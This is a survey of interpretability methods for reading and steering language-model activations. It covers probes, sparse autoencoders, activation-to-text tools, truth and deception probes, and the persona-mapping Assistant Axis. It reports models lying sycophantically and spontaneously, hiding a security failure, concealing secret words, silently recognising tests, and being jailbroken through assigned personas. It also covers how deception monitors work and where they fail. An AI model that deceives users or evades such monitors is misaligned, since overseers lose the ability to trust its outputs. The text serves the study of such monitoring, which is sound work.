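When real activations have thousands of dimensions and there are only a few hundred examples, some directions appear almost noise-free by chance, and Σ⁻¹ greatly magnifies any small group difference along them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies this problem in probes fitted by ordinary least squares, which for two groups gives the same direction as LDA. Without regularisation (a penalty such as λ‖w‖²), the weights concentrated on directions whose measured relation to the target was no larger than sampling error and did not recur on new prompts. Swapping activations along those directions did not change the model's output in the expected way.

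Regularisation adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ, so that w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ. This brings w closer to δ but loses some accuracy. In the example, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4), which is 22 degrees from δ and separates the groups by 1.39 standard deviations. *Pretty Linear Liars* does not claim that a regularised probe finds the directions that the network uses. Some researchers go further and fit probes only within subspaces known to influence the output.

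The difference in means doesn't guarantee that either. It reflects how the two groups of examples differ, including any confounds. In the earlier three-entry toy model, δ is (1, 1, 0), so half of its squared length comes from the first entry, which has no effect because later layers never read it. Still, δ is the better default for steering, and a regularised probe can be worth the extra trouble for monitoring.

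Noise also affects comparisons between two probes, since their weights may differ mainly in dimensions where activations barely vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore replace the ordinary cosine with

wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × w_bᵀΣw_b),

where Σ is now the covariance of the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose activations have 8,192 entries, the truth data effectively filled fewer than 100 dimensions. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

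### Which layer and which tokens

Before any of these calculations, researchers have to choose which tokens to record activations from. A token's activation can reflect only the text up to that token, because attention doesn't extend to later tokens. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", where the model can't yet distinguish the two meanings at the word "bar". The last token of a prompt is therefore a natural choice for a property of the whole prompt, while a trait that shows in the model's writing requires activations from the response tokens.

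Averaging activations over the response suppresses the peculiarities of single words, but it also dilutes any local signal. If a 200-token answer contains one five-token lie, a shift at those five tokens moves the average by only a fortieth as much. Ying and colleagues compared three options for training (the last token, the average, and every token as a separate example) and three estimators (difference in means, logistic regression and LDA). They chose logistic regression on averaged tokens at layer 33 because it transferred best between kinds of truth. Transfer was a good reason for the choice, but the result covers only reading truth in one model. Five layers, three estimators and three token schemes make 45 candidates, and the best of 45 on a given dataset will look better than it is, so it needs to be confirmed on fresh data.

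The best layer also depends on the purpose. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, tested the difference in means at two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Its AUROC for detection fell slightly, from 0.955 at layer 20 to 0.921 at layer 31, but its steering score halved, from 0.322 to 0.158. By a late layer, the model has already done much of the computation that a researcher might want to influence.

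Different estimators can give different directions even at the same layer and token. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on number puzzles, where a program can check after each step whether the solution is still reachable. They computed directions from probe weights, from differences in means, and by directly optimising a vector to make correct answers more likely. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the model's working. The differences in means varied least across token positions. In the residual stream, the optimised vector lay hardly more in the plane of the other two directions than a random vector would. None of the directions consistently improved the model's reasoning when added. The results may not hold for orientations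 in a chat model, because this model is tiny and the property studied is correctness, but they are a good reason not to rely on one estimator.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far can only find an orientation that a researcher has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a dictionary of directions, called features, from many unlabelled activations, and researchers label the features afterwards. The usual motivation for SAEs is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more concepts than an activation has entries by giving the concepts nearly perpendicular directions.

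An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

In Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the number of non-zero strengths, so only a few features are active at once. In the sparsest SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used, around ten of 131,000 features are active at once.

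Each SAE feature has encoder weights, which act as a filter, and a decoder vector, which acts as a pattern. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder vector as the feature's direction, citing Haufe and colleagues, because the encoder weights may partly serve to cancel noise. To steer, they set the feature's strength to a chosen value α and add back the part of the activation h that the SAE failed to rebuild. The result is h + (α − z_f)d_f, where z_f is the feature's current strength and d_f is its decoder vector. This is ordinary steering, except that the amount of d_f added depends on the activation.

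The dictionary's features are unlabeled, and there may not be one for the orientation a researcher cares about. Features learned from single tokens tend to be about syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson, in the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), average the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and train the SAE on the averages. In one test, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The strongest features of a per-token SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the turn-averaged SAE was for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying one turn among ten (74%, against 95% for per-token features), because per-token features often reveal specific phrases. These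 results are preliminary, but they suggest that averaging helps for broad traits, much as it does with contrast sets.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most single neurons are understandable as they are. A neuron in an MLP adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so each neuron already has a steering direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this in open-weight models. The neurons they selected steered about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

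### AxBench and the replies to it

AxBench compared most of these methods on the same test. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and created 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. They tested two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

For detection, they measured how well each method identified new passages containing the concept, including hard cases that used a related word in another sense. For steering, a judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table gives averages over both models and all four layers.

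| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

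The probe and the difference in means are tied at detection, but the difference in means scores more than twice as high at steering. This is expected if the probe's weights are filters. It isn't proof, partly because Wu and colleagues scaled each push by the largest projection in the detection data. Projections onto a low-noise direction tend to be small, so the probe may have been given weaker pushes. However, they chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept.

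AxBench introduces ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector for both detecting a concept and steering toward it. The training loss is lower when adding the vector makes the model more likely to produce the example responses. In AxBench's tests, ReFT-r1 steered better than every other direction-based method but worse than asking for the concept in the prompt.

Two features of the data limit what AxBench can show about orientations. Most of the concepts are topics or words, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples that contain a concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote those that don't, so for all 500 concepts, the concept's presence is confounded with which model wrote the example. The low score for paired differences is also little evidence of how matched pairs would perform, because Wu and colleagues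 paired the examples at random. Many of their pairs contained two examples from the same group, and most differed in topic.

The poor result for SAEs drew the most replies. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so many published labels were evidently wrong or too narrow, but steering didn't improve. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They matched each feature to the tag it best predicted, dropped features with little direct effect on the output, and kept the best 50 matches per forum. On several forums, these features scored about the same for steering in Gemma-2-9B as AxBench's figure for LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning, though prompting still scored higher.

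This result is better evidence that SAE features can steer well than that SAEs are a good way to steer towards a given concept. AxBench fixed its concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which a good feature existed. Their tags are also simpler, which helped prompting too. But simpler tags can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between SAE features and prompting mostly closed when they scored only whether the concept appeared. More surprisingly, dropping the filter for output effects made only a modest difference, and features chosen just for matching a tag usually steered towards it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer.

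### Translating activations into text

A newer unsupervised approach describes an activation in English instead of using a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable from a cold start, so both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text preceding each activation.

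Anthropic used these tools before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested without saying so. The auditors needed to back up such findings with other methods, and did, because a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A false description can also contain enough information if the two copies have come to share a code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) consistently found such codes in a synthetic setting where the truth was known. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour during training, but also contained more unsupported details. It kept the gains and slowed the growth of unsupported details by training the verbalizer against the whole range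 of activations that fit a description instead of a single one.

The same tools can describe a direction. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. For most of these models, the description of the difference revealed the word. A researcher could use the same method on a difference in means to discover that a supposed honesty direction actually represents something else, such as formal prose. A description that mentions honesty would be weaker evidence, because these tools often invent details.

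*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) sets out Anthropic's position that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. They are increasingly needed because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

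## Testing whether a direction reads the same orientation in new situations

Researchers usually first test a new direction on held-out examples, which come from the same contrast set but weren't used to fit the direction. A high score shows that the direction works beyond its training examples, but the held-out examples have the same confounds. If an instruction to lie precedes every dishonest answer and no honest one in both sets, a direction that detects only the instruction will get a perfect score.

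Even ruling out memorisation requires a careful split between training and test data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using about 450 statements per model and 6 to 12 transcripts of each statement. They kept all the transcripts of a statement on the same side of the split, because otherwise a probe could have done well by memorising which answer to each statement was the lie.

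### Control tasks

A probe may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model, a concern that goes back to work on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and using the same tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

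A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its extra tenth of a point on the real task means little, because it could also memorise most of the random tags. Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

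*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to the control task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the task rewards pure memorisation and is unlike language. Researchers can instead design a control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by reading a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position helps predict the label. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

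Researchers usually compute a difference in means on one set of prompts and score it on another, so it cannot have memorised the test labels. The bigger risk is that the direction depends on how they worded the prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* measures this for evaluation awareness by putting identical task texts inside different evaluation and deployment wordings. Two directions from the same pair of wordings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. Changing the deployment wording also reversed the apparent relationship between model size and awareness of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between detection score and log model size was +0.94 with one deployment wording and −0.82 with another, with the same evaluation wording in both cases. Adding more tasks with the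 same wordings would have made each direction look more stable without revealing this dependence on wording.

### Earlier disputes over truth directions

Changing the topic is a mild test of transfer. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 12 facts in each of geography, science and history. A probe fitted on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe that detected the game prompt would have scored just as well.

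Researchers have disagreed about whether truth directions still work after larger changes since 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to separate true from false statements using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. Marks and Tegmark found directions that transferred across topics and sentence structures. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on others, but that training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer. Azizian and colleagues later reported that the directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular.

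Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of this form. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, so they consistently scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers, probes fitted the same way worked on both forms.

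Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negation with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 12, the layer they analysed, each direction accounts for about a third of the truth-related variance. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for 38% and the general one for about 10%, while in the middle layers the general one becomes the larger of the two. Because the balance shifts across layers, the pair seems to be a stage in the model's processing.

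Transfer also depends on the difficulty of the task. Probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on those statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so their truth was partly readable, but a probe trained on the two-city version of the task reached only 0.57 on them. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. This made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the old ones. Yet probes trained on two-step arithmetic, which had transferred weakly to simple facts, now transferred to them with an average AUROC of 0.96. Researchers using different layers, tasks or prompts could easily have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

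### The Truthfulness Spectrum study

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute are right. Their hypothesis is that a model has truth directions of many degrees of generality, from some that work everywhere to others that work for only one kind of statement. They tested it mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with the probes described in the previous section, and began with five kinds of truth:

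- definitional: a triangle has three sides;
- empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level;
- logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C;
- fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor;
- ethical: judgements about whether an action is wrong.

The first four have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. The ethical set has 4,000 examples.

The study adds two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model a science question to learn which answer it believed. They then asked again, with a biography of a user who has a doctorate and favours a particular answer. The example counts as a lie if the model switches to a different answer that the user favours. In the matching honest example, the user favours the answer the model already believed. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.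 Llama-3.3-70B switched in only 8.5% of cases.

For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so true ones count as lies. This reverses the usual labels, so a probe for literal falsehood should have an AUROC near 0, while a probe for defying the user's expectation should have one near 1.

The AUROC was above 0.95 within each domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but scored about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to get true and false backwards. This makes sense if it had partly learned to treat true statements as suspicious, much as Jayabahu's truth probes learned the prescribed answer. A single probe trained on all the domains together did about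 as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

That recovery is weaker evidence for a shared truth direction than it looks, because the joint probe was trained on sycophantic and expectation-inverted examples, so its success on them isn't transfer. Suppose that factual falsehoods shift an activation by (1, 0) and sycophantic lies shift it by (0, 1). These shifts are orthogonal, so a probe along either one can't detect the other, but a probe along (1, 1) detects both. Joint training can therefore produce a probe that works on every kind of falsehood in its training data by adding separate signals. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared direction, because a probe trained only on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. In the example above, a probe trained on only one kind of falsehood would perform at chance on the other.

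### Why the weighted cosine predicts transfer

The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly, so it would not have revealed this sharing. The covariance-weighted cosine from the previous section tracked transfer closely because it gives little weight to dimensions that can't affect a probe's ranking of the examples.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, show why the relation is so nearly a straight line. Take a probe trained elsewhere and let s be the gap between its average scores for true and false statements in the new data, measured in standard deviations. If the scores within each group are normally distributed, then

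AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now compare this probe with the best probe for the new data. If the two groups are equally large and the best probe separates them very well, the weighted cosine is approximately

c = s/√(4 + s²).

Both quantities rise with s and then flatten out in nearly the same way, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line, AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56c.

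| Separation s | Weighted cosine c | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.56c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In two smaller models, at other layers and for unrelated tasks such as classifying gender, a straight-line fit on the weighted cosine explained more than 93% of the variation in transfer. A fit on the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The weighted cosine explained only 79% when the directions were differences in means, which can be far from the best probe.

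The derivation also makes the original result less surprising. The weighted cosine and the AUROC both measure how well the old probe separates the new data, so their agreement is a fact about linear probes and has little to do with truth. Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe fitted on labelled examples of the new kind, and a researcher who has those examples could measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine's main use is to keep researchers from treating a low ordinary cosine as proof that two probes read different things.

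### Separating general from specific directions

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from every activation, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated. This gives a series of perpendicular directions that each have to work across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading (from an existing benchmark of strategic deception), and the next few also did well.

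After removing the general directions, they repeated the procedure within each domain. The resulting directions were accurate in their own domain but mostly near chance in the others. An ordinary probe wouldn't find these directions because it mixes them with the general ones.

The general probes succeed repeatedly, which rules out the simplest version of the two-entry example. Removing the direction (1, 1) turns the factual shift (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and the sycophantic shift (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5). These point in opposite directions, so no second probe can detect both. If several perpendicular probes work in succession, each kind of falsehood must leave several signals in the activations. But the procedure can't show whether each general direction is a single shared signal or another sum of separate ones.

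In a second experiment, the researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to read one of the five kinds of truth, then trained new probes on the others. The new probes were still nearly perfect within their own domains, but they transferred to only some of the other domains, and which ones depended on the kind of truth that had been erased. Different kinds of truth therefore seem to overlap partially, sharing different subsets of directions.

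The general directions were less successful at steering. The steering experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. It measured how much steering changed the difference between the log-probability of the correct answer and that of the wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The effect was smallest where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. The questions also resemble the factual data behind many of the specific directions. The specific direction for sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general one did, which suggests that including sycophancy is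 part of why the general direction performed poorly.

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, may be why sycophantic lying is so distinct. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the probes had much stronger regularisation. Ying and colleagues suggest this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence so far is only a correlation, and the shift could equally result from models learning to be sycophantic.

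### Probes for different types of deception

Sycophancy is one of many ways to deceive, so a single deception probe may have trouble with others too. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 9B with probes trained on pairs of instructions. They placed the same factual statement after a system prompt asking for honesty and after one asking for deception, and trained the probe to tell which prompt preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

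The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes trained with different prompts, facts, layers and token choices. The choice of facts explained only 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt explained 71.0%. A second experiment used prompts for 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses. A generic honest/deceptive prompt gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

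The last figure overestimates what a developer could achieve, because it comes from picking the best of 16 probes on the test data itself. Natarajan and colleagues checked whether the choice carries over to other data. The probe that ranked first on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. They also generated new test sets for each type. The probe for the matching type beat the generic probe in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only 8. Matching therefore helps, but several probes seem to respond to the same thing. The scores from six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. Natarajan and colleagues accept that part of what the probes detect may be a shared signal of deceptive intent.

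The word "intent" goes a little beyond the data, since a probe that detects being told to deceive would fit the training labels just as well. The generic probe did worst on a dataset where the model's role pressures it to lie. Its AUROC there was 0.374, below chance. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. It may have been detecting a departure from the assigned role. A probe trained on dishonesty under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697 on the same dataset.

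Goyal and colleagues found a similar drop between types in larger models, using small neural networks as probes. After training on instructed lies, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on other instructed lies and 0.67 on new types. Training on more instructed lies slightly reduced transfer on average, with the decline starting after about 560 transcripts. In Llama, the drop was smallest on a dataset whose prompts can also tell the model to lie. On another dataset, where the model gives a different answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, the AUROC was 0.49.

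### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most training data contain instructed lies because these are easy to collect, but a monitor has to catch spontaneous lies, which nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every scenario contained a fact followed by a question about it. The instructed version included an instruction to be honest or to deceive, while the spontaneous version included only a reason to deceive. A judge model labelled the spontaneous responses as honest, as fabrications or as omissions.

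Averaged over the response, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where chance is about 0.01. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. Transfer was worse the other way. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. A probe trained on instructed examples can rely on the instruction, which is missing in spontaneous cases. Training on spontaneous examples makes the probe use some other feature, which is evidently also present in instructed deception.

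Probes trained on instructed examples transferred poorly to spontaneous responses when the task was to classify the type of deception. They correctly classified 99.5% of the honest responses but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

The instructed directions usually worked better for steering. On prompts that told the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction cut the average deception score from 92.8 to 6.9 out of 100, while subtracting the spontaneous direction cut it to 37.8. Both directions also turned most spontaneous fabrications into honest answers (97% and 86%), although random directions did this 35% of the time. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604).

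Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Their detectors for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but were at or near chance on spontaneous lies. Their test was stricter than Luikham's because they always compared a lie with a truthful response to the same prompt. Luikham sorted responses from many scenarios into honest and deceptive groups, so differences between scenarios may have helped the probes. However, the spontaneous lies they collected were few and subtle. In one that the detector missed, the model told the user about the security failure it was supposed to hide. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be due to responses that were doubtfully labeled as lies.

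### One honesty direction or several

These results could mean that models have no single honesty direction, only separate signals for factual error, sycophancy, concealment and so on. Alternatively, a general direction may exist, but probes trained on one kind of example miss it because a narrower signal or a confound is easier to learn.

The evidence so far suggests that different kinds of honesty partly share a signal. Separate signals alone can't explain why a definitional-truth probe works on empirical statements, or why a probe trained on spontaneous deception detects instructed deception so well. But a single direction doesn't easily explain why erasing one kind of truth disrupts transfer to some domains and not others. Poor transfer doesn't distinguish the two explanations, since it is expected under both. Success after joint training doesn't either, because a sum of separate signals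 can also work on every kind of lie in the training set. For now, a paper that reports "the honesty direction" should say which kinds of honesty it has tested.

A better test would leave whole kinds of deception out of the training data. A researcher could train probes on two kinds, then four, then eight, keeping the total number of examples the same, and test each probe on a kind it has never seen. If the model has a general deception direction, the scores should climb towards those of a probe trained on the missing kind, but if it has only separate signals, they should level off well below. Liu and colleagues' result with more than 40 datasets favours a general direction, but it concerns whether statements are correct, not whether the model is choosing to deceive. The researcher would also need new ways of eliciting lies for the unseen kinds, because otherwise the probe may be recognising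 a familiar prompt, as it could in Nyoma's fiction game.

Steering offers a second test of whether sycophancy and factual honesty depend on separate signals or one general direction. If the signals are separate, steering should be able to reduce sycophantic lying without changing how the model answers factual questions, and the reverse. If there is one direction, changing either behavior should change the other. Luikham's directions worked across instructed and spontaneous deception, which fits a shared cause. But both settings involve hiding a fact stated in the prompt. Sycophantic lying, where transfer is worst, would be a harder test.

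## Mapping many personas and traits together

A contrast set yields a direction for any orientation a researcher names, even if the model barely represents that distinction. Researchers can also extract hundreds of persona or trait vectors from one model and compute their principal components. The leading components are the directions along which the vectors differ most, and researchers don't have to choose these directions in advance.

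The list of personas still matters because the first component is the direction in which activations vary most across the list. A feature that is present in a fraction p of the personas and shifts their activations by a length L contributes a variance of p(1 − p)L². If half the personas are fantastical and fantasy shifts activations by 2, it contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. If a tenth are villains and villainy shifts activations by 3, it contributes 0.09 × 9 = 0.81. Assuming the two features are perpendicular and uncorrelated across the list, the first component then lies along fantasy, even though villainy shifts activations further. If 30% of the personas are villains, villainy contributes 0.21 × 9 = 1.89, and the first component lies along villainy instead. A long and varied list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

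### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* has the largest map of this kind, covering Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to oracle and hive, and had it write five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI) and none. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, and dropped any group with fewer than ten responses. This left 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

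Four principal components account for 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component has bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles have similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair of models. Using the same roles and prompts for each model should produce some agreement, but it can't explain all of it, because the later components come from the same roles and prompts and agree less. The second component has swarms and hives at one end and teenagers and amateurs at the other in Qwen and Llama, which correlate at 0.89, while Gemma's correlation with each of them is below 0.61.

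The researchers then located the default Assistant, the helpful character that post-training teaches a chat model to play. They collected another 1,200 responses with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". On the first component, the average of these responses sits almost at the edge of the range that the roles cover, 3% of the way in. On each of the next nine, it is 27% to 50% of the way in from the nearer edge. They therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

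(mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully role-played role vectors).

This is an ordinary difference in means, with hundreds of characters as the second group. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in every model. The researchers recommend using the difference for other models, because their first component may measure something else. They also repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles. The first component again looked like the Assistant, with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other.

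To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers steered the models along it while asking questions such as "What is your name?" The prompts assigned 50 roles close to the Assistant. Unsteered models usually play these roles while still identifying as an AI. Qwen, told that it was a debugger, normally gave its name as Qwen. Steered away from the Assistant, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, while Llama took on human and nonhuman ones equally often. Very strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

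Steering towards the Assistant made the models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers). The researchers used 1,100 prompts that assign a persona likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Steering lowered the rate significantly, mostly by making the models redirect their answers to something harmless rather than refuse.

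### Drift over a conversation

A model can also leave the Assistant's range without a jailbreak. The researchers had a second model play the user in 100 conversations in each of four areas, each up to 15 turns long. The responses stayed in the Assistant's usual range on the axis during coding and writing help, but moved far towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This happened in all three tested models, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

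The movement that the researchers call persona drift is less gradual than the name suggests. A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next response landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. So a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, and it drifts largely because the conversation changes. Some of the movement may also reflect tone. Replies to a distressed user probably share emotional language with dramatic role-play, which would lower the reading even if the model hadn't changed character.

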